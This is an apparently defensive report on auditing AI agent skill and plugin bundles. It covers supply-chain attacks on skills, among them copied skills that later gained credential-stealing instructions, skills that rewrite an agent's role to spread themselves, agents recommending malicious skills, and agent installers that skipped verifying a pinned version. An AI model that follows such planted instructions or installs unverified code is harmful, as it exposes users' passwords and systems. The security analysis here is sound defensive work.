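Snyk (2026) reported prompt injection in 36% of skills, while Liu, Wang and colleagues had found it in 0.7%. The two teams collected their skills only about two months apart, so the fifty-fold difference more likely comes from what each team counted and where it looked than from a wave of attacks. The lower figure may be too low, because scanners have trouble recognizing harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

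A rising count of malicious skills doesn't necessarily mean rising risk. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. But the total supply of skills was also growing, and SkillsMP quadrupled in six months, so the share of skills that are malicious may have risen much less than the count.

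ESET, Koi, Snyk and Zenity all sell protection against such threats, so they have a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers. Their counts may still be right, and these firms often find attacks before anyone else does. But their incentive is a reason to prefer figures that state the total number examined and clearly define what counts as malicious.

Choosing a popular skill offers little protection. On SkillsMP, Pandey's team found signs of a threat in 5.8% of the skills with the fewest stars in its sample and 6.6% of those with the most. On ClawHub, the rate was 4.6% among the least downloaded skills and 2.0% among the most downloaded. But the skills in which Li, Guo and colleagues confirmed weaknesses caused by carelessness were somewhat more popular than other skills that contain code. Download counts may help users a little in avoiding malicious skills on ClawHub, but a high count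 is no evidence that the code is well written.

### Clean at first, harmful six days later

An attack in July 2026 shows why popularity can mislead. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a nearly identical name. The copies first appeared on the registry skills.sh on July 5, unchanged and harmless. On July 11, the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The listings stayed the same, so the altered skills kept the installs and reputation the clean ones had earned.

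The skills were among the most popular on skills.sh that day and still trending when Zenity Labs noticed them on August 1. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The same attacker had also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Other people spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the harmful skills stayed up for about three weeks. This suggests that people were watching PyPI, the older registry, much more closely than skills.sh, though one attacker's case is too little evidence to compare the two in general.

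The skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total by August 2, but Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The total counts a person once for each of the related skills they installed, and again for each repeat install. It also includes installs from before July 11, when the files were still clean. Even the altered version had no effect unless the agent reached the harmful instructions and followed them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put "victims" and the 1.7 million in one headline, though its text explains that the installs did not represent unique users.

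Zenity announced its findings a few days later, along with a new free service that runs skills in a sandbox and reports what they do. Zenity also described another malicious skill that had over 250,000 installs and had gone undetected for several months. The same caution applies to that install count.

Zenity Labs warns that removing a listing may leave copied instructions on users' machines and in other repositories and catalogues. A developer who installed one of these skills in July therefore still has to delete it and replace any passwords or keys it may have exposed.

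### One harmful file, many agents

Agents from different companies can load the same skill because they share a format, so an attacker doesn't need a separate version for each vendor. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that developers use skills.rest and SkillsMP to find skills for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini. Skill-Inject showed that models vary a great deal in whether they follow harmful instructions, but an attacker needs only some of the agents to comply.

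Many malicious skills rely little on how a model behaves. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite before doing the promised work. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classified 34 of 82 hidden malicious skills in a separate collection as installers of harmful software. Once such software is running, it does the same damage whichever model started it.

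A few cases look more like a hostile behavioral bundle. *MalSkillBench* describes two skills that redefine the agent's role. One of their scripts rewrites the agent's prompt so that collecting prompts and spreading the skill become part of its job. This kind of attack depends more on the model, because the agent has to adopt the new role.

Agents can help spread harmful files. Forkast reports a test in which Claude Code recommended a malicious skill repository and explained how to install it. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious tool server, a program that connects agents to an outside service. These single examples don't show how often this happens, but they mean that a second vendor's agent is not an independent check on the first one's recommendation.

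A team that uses several agents may also have a separate copy of a bundle in each harness. If the bundle turns out to be harmful, deleting it from Claude Code will not remove it from Codex CLI or Gemini CLI.

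## How well can a bundle be audited?

An audit has to determine whether a bundle's files are dangerous and whether they have the promised effect on the model that will load them. These questions are largely independent. Dhuri's rules file contained nothing malicious, yet it lowered Codex CLI's test score by almost a third. A malicious skill can do its advertised job perfectly while it steals passwords. Most auditing tools check only for danger, and they miss much of it. To check the effect, a developer has to run the agent with and without the files.

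### Reading the files

Someone who knows the project can judge things that no general tool can, such as whether a rule to delete untested code suits a team whose old code has no tests. The Karpathy-inspired file takes a few minutes to read, but a library like Superpowers takes much longer, and every update needs another reading.

Auditing a bundle by reading it works only if the reader sees the same text the model receives. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills. Reading the raw file is safer than reading the formatted page on a website, because the harness passes the raw text to the model.

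Even a careful reader can't review what a file will fetch later. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, describes skills that cite web addresses meant only as placeholders. Manifold Security found that these addresses led to scams. Plugins, which can package skills with hooks and connections to outside servers, have the same problem. Red Hat (2026) points out that the owner of such a server can change what it returns without a commit, a review or an automated test.

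### Scanning for patterns

A pattern-matching scanner searches a skill for things that often appear in attacks, such as a script that reads a password file and then contacts the internet. It works quickly, gives the same result every time, and can't be manipulated by instructions in the text it inspects. But finding a suspicious command doesn't show why the author put it there.

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a scanner performs. Their scanner combines five kinds of evidence, including dangerous commands, unusual combinations of software packages, and differences between what a skill declares and what its code does. They tested it on 2,000 public skills, which they treated as harmless, and 266 malicious skills covering 16 types of attack. They made the malicious skills themselves, mostly by inserting an attack into a real skill.

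The scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills. Of the skills it flagged, 63% were malicious in a single run and 89% in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. These results imply false alarms on about 5% of the harmless skills in the single run and about 1% in cross-validation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could disguise an attack better than they did, so the scanner might catch less than 62% in practice.

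### When most alarms are false

Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends partly on how many of the skills a scanner checks are malicious. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row describes a registry of 10,000 skills and a scanner that catches 60% of the malicious ones.

| Invented case | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | False alarms | Share of flagged skills that are malicious |
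| - | - | - | - | - |
| 20 malicious skills, 5% false-alarm rate | 12 | 8 | 499 | 2% |
| 20 malicious skills, 1% false-alarm rate | 12 | 8 | 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 malicious skills, 5% false-alarm rate | 600 | 400 | 450 | 57% |

In the first case, someone who investigates all 511 flagged skills will find 12 malicious ones. The scanner is equally accurate in the last case, but more than half of its flags are correct because malicious skills are 50 times as common. This also explains why 63% of the flags were correct in the *SkillsMetric* test, where nearly 12% of the skills were malicious. At the 0.16% rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in two registries, only about 2% of the same scanner's flags would be correct.

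A clean result is also less informative than it appears. In the first case, passing the scan lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 1,200, but that chance is low mainly because few skills were malicious to begin with. In the last case, about 1 in 22 of the skills that pass is malicious.

Real scans show the same problem. When Chen and colleagues ran their scanner on 138,133 public skills, it flagged 2,414, or 1.75%. They inspected those with the highest scores and found mostly legitimate security tools, which need dangerous-looking commands to work. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 2,414 would take one person about ten working weeks. The scan can't show how many of the skills were safe, because it covered only the SKILL.md files and not the accompanying scripts, where, according to the paper, malicious code is usually found.

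### Asking a model to review the skill

A language model can take a command's purpose into account, for example by recognizing that a skill for testing a company's defenses needs tools that a skill for formatting documents does not.

There is some evidence that scanning skills with a model works. People who checked skills that the model in Pandey and colleagues' study had judged harmless found no missed threats, though a second scan sometimes gave a different verdict.

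Chen and colleagues made a rougher comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran malicious skills in a sandbox containing fake passwords. When the attack was in code, Claude mentioned a threat in 69.3% of cases and Gemini in 29.6%. Any output containing a word such as "malicious" or "warning" counted as a mention, even if the model then carried out part of the attack. Claude leaked the planted secret in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini in 12 of 236.

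The two models didn't face exactly the same attacks, and both are now old. Nobody asked them to review the skills, and they might have done better if someone had. The test also included no harmless skills, so it can't measure how often either model would raise a false alarm. Still, the models differed so much in their awareness of the attacks that knowing an AI reviewed a skill is of little use without knowing which model it was.

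A reviewing model has weaknesses that a pattern-matching scanner lacks. It reads the text it is judging, so the text may mislead it just as it could mislead the agent. A reviewer who has a skill but not the repository it came from also can't see the documentation that explains an odd command, and may mistake legitimate code for an attack. Such mistakes probably make malicious skills look more common than they are. Even with manual review, Liu, Wang and colleagues could not tell malicious from legitimate for most of the riskiest skills in their study.

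For large registries, Chen and colleagues propose using the fast scanner first, having a model review the suspicious cases, and running skills in a sandbox as a final safeguard. Their scanner checks more than 100 skills per second, compared with about one for a model, so screening reduces the cost of model review by a factor of about 50. However, a harmful skill that the scanner scores as safe never reaches the model. A developer who wants to install a single bundle doesn't need this saving and can have a model read every file, including scripts.

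Tools can find some problems in SKILL.md text, but no available tool can guarantee that the text is harmless. Red Hat describes this text as the only part of a Claude Code plugin with "no automated defense", which is too pessimistic if it means that tools find nothing.

### An approval covers one version at one moment

A person or tool that approves a skill assesses the files as they are that day, but that single approval stays in force long afterward. Li and colleagues contrast this with the old ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI reviewed before publication and users switched on separately for each conversation.

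*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June 2026 test of how reliable clean scans are. The security company AIR published a harmless test skill and promoted it with an Instagram ad. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

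The scanners were right in one sense, because the files contained no malicious code and the skill collected only users' email addresses. But the skill relied on outside material that AIR could have changed after the scan, so a scanner's verdict applies only to the files it inspected, not to everything the agent may load later. We can't infer from this result how often scanners miss skills that are already harmful.

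AIR has reason to make the result sound dramatic because it sells a firewall that checks skills and plugins (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). In a later post, AIR wrote that it had "seized control of over 26,000 agents", which suggests far more than collecting email addresses.

### Four agents that did not check the pin

People usually guard against later changes by pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact reviewed version. Git, the program behind most code repositories, gives each saved version a commit hash, a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents, so changing a file produces a version with a different hash. GitHub's reference page for Copilot's command-line agent recommends pinning for installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", two ways a repository's owner can change which version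 a name refers to.

On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report the reviewed version as installed. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, named after the flaw, explains that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the agent itself looks up the pinned version.

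Automatic updates made this worse. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins by default. An attacker could therefore replace a plugin that was harmless when the user installed it, without the user doing anything.

AIR had informed the vendors in June. The table shows how their responses differed as of late September, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages.

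| Product | Fix | Public information from the vendor |
| - | - | - |
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released June 16 | Release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | Changelog lists a check of pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

Anthropic's release notes for the corrected version cover matters such as dropped connections and mouse-wheel scrolling, and would have given a developer no reason to update urgently. By September 18, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no entry in CVE, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities.

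According to The Next Web's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the fix is one line of code that compares what the agent received with the pin and stops the installation if they differ. AIR again had a commercial interest in the disclosure, and it wrote in its post that customers of two AIR products were not affected. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

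Anyone who still uses Gemini CLI can't rely on a plugin's pin, and the same was true of Copilot when Digital Matters checked. Digital Matters advises teams to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins point to. A team can also copy the reviewed files into its own repository and load them from there. The original author then can't change them, and any edit by a colleague shows up as a commit that others can review. But the team won't receive the author's corrections until someone copies a new version.

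### What a pin, a signature or a registry check certifies

Even a pin that the agent verifies shows only that the files haven't changed. If the reviewer overlooked a harmful line, the pin preserves it. The pin also doesn't cover web pages that the skill links to or packages it downloads without a fixed version.

A digital signature adds information about the source. The publisher signs the files with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that these exact files were signed with that secret key. A signature check could have exposed the copies of Paperclip's skills in the July attack, but only for users who knew Paperclip's real public key and required a signature that matched it. A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest or competent, or that nobody has stolen the secret key.

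The plugin format that Copilot shares with other products has no standard place for a signature. The manifest, a file that describes the plugin, must contain a name and a reference to the format. GitHub also lists optional fields such as author, license and version, but none for the permissions that the plugin needs. Anyone can fill in the author field with any text. A publisher can still sign the repository, but each product's developers decide whether the product checks that signature.

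Registry checks vary. SkillsMP scans skills at installation, while ClawHub seems to require no review before publication. A clean registry scan shows only that one scanner found nothing suspicious in one version of a skill, and it has the same limits as any other scan.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published an Agentic Skills Top 10. As Trent describes it, the list treats malicious skills and compromised suppliers as critical risks. It also covers skills with more permissions than they need, weak isolation, and untrusted outside instructions. The list is useful as a checklist, especially for the last three risks, which a search for malicious code can easily miss, but it doesn't certify any skill. A seller who calls a skill "OWASP compliant" would still have to say who checked it, against which points, and in which version.

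| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
| - | - | - |
| Verified pin | The files match the chosen version | Whether that version is safe |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed these files | Whether the signer deserves trust |
| Registry scan | The scanner found nothing suspicious | Missed attacks and later changes |
| Review against OWASP's list | The reviewer considered the listed risks | How well the reviewer checked them |

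None of these checks shows whether the bundle improves an agent's work, and even a signed, pinned and thoroughly scanned file may have no effect on the model that loads it.

### Testing for the promised effect

The Tessl study compared agents' work with and without published skills, but its scores can't replace the same kind of test on a team's own work.

Suppose a team wants to know whether the Karpathy-inspired file makes its agent ask about unclear requests. The team collects requests from its own projects, some complete and some missing an important detail. Before running anything, it decides what will count as a useful question. It then runs each request in two fresh sessions, one with the file and one without, using the same model and harness versions.

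The complete requests matter as much as the unclear ones, because an agent that asks a question every time would score perfectly on the unclear ones but be tiresome to use. A person or a model playing the user also has to answer the agent's questions.

The team should also confirm that the agent loaded the file. Copilot's command-line agent silently ignores a plugin's skill if the project has its own skill with the same name. The shared plugin format makes only skills and tool servers portable. Hooks and rules remain specific to each product, so a bundle that relies on a hook to load its initial instructions may install correctly in another product and then do nothing.

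A third condition, like the neutral file in Dhuri's study, makes the result easier to interpret. A team could also compare the bundle with one plain sentence that asks for the same behavior. If the sentence works just as well, as it did in Implicator's test of the test-first skill, the team has far less text to audit.

A program should score the results where possible. If a person or a model has to judge them, the auditor should hide which condition produced each result. A model's verdicts also need checking against human ones, since the main judge in the Harness-IF study often disagreed with people.

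### How many runs a test needs

The number of sessions needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. The table shows how many sessions give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that an agent without the bundle shows the desired behavior in half of its sessions.

| Behavior without → with the bundle | Sessions in each condition | Total for one model |
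| - | - | - |
| 50% → 90% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% → 70% | 93 | 186 |
| 50% → 60% | 388 | 776 |
| 50% → 55% | 1,565 | 3,130 |

Each time the effect halves, the test needs about four times as many sessions. A very large effect shows up quickly. Even with four sessions on each side, a split as complete as the one in Implicator's test would occur only about 3% of the time if the skill had no effect. But most developers can't detect a five-point improvement or rule out a five-point loss by trying a bundle for a week.

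Testing one model is affordable, but the cost adds up for several. JetBrains' caveman sessions cost roughly 50 cents each, so 776 of them would cost nearly $400. Testing three vendors' agents would take more than 2,300 sessions. Using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce the number of sessions needed, because differences in task difficulty then affect both conditions equally. Repeating a few tasks hundreds of times is a poor shortcut because it gives precise results for those tasks but very little information about others.

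Auditing a bundle with many rules can also produce false positives. If a team tests 20 behaviors separately at the 5% level and the bundle affects none of them, on average one will still appear to change. The team can avoid this by choosing one or two behaviors in advance and retesting any other apparent change.

Trial runs are much worse at ruling out rare harm. If an agent does nothing harmful in 20 sessions, the true rate of harmful sessions could still be as high as about one in seven. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 sessions without an incident. Even then, the limit applies only to situations like those in the trial, and a malicious skill may contain code that stays inactive during a test. Running a skill in a sandbox therefore usefully supplements reading and scanning it, but can't replace them.

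### Repeating the test

An audit result applies only to the model, harness and bundle version tested, and vendors often change the model and harness. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code has seven dated entries between October 30 and November 10, 2026. On November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model, and Anthropic immediately switched Pro and Max users who had saved Fable 5.1 to the new version, though they could switch back by selecting the older model by name.

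Claude Code's rules for loading skills changed twice in the same week. From November 6, users who had turned on the command sandbox no longer got skills from subfolders of the folder where they had started Claude Code, unless they moved into those subfolders. From November 9, skill folders inside the plugin directory stopped loading when Claude worked on files there. These changes affect only certain setups, where a skill could stop working without anyone editing it.

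Since November 3, a subagent that runs on a different model from the main conversation has used its own model's effort setting instead of the session's. This could also change how a bundle works when it divides a job among subagents, as Superpowers can, even if the developer changes neither the main model nor the bundle. A useful test record therefore includes the harness version, the bundle's commit hash, and every agent's model and effort setting.

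Few teams can run hundreds of sessions after every update. A team can instead keep about 20 tasks on which the bundle once made a large difference and rerun them after each update, which will show whether the file has stopped loading or lost most of its effect. The full test can wait until the default model changes or the author releases a new version. A new version also needs another safety check, because the earlier approval doesn't cover it.
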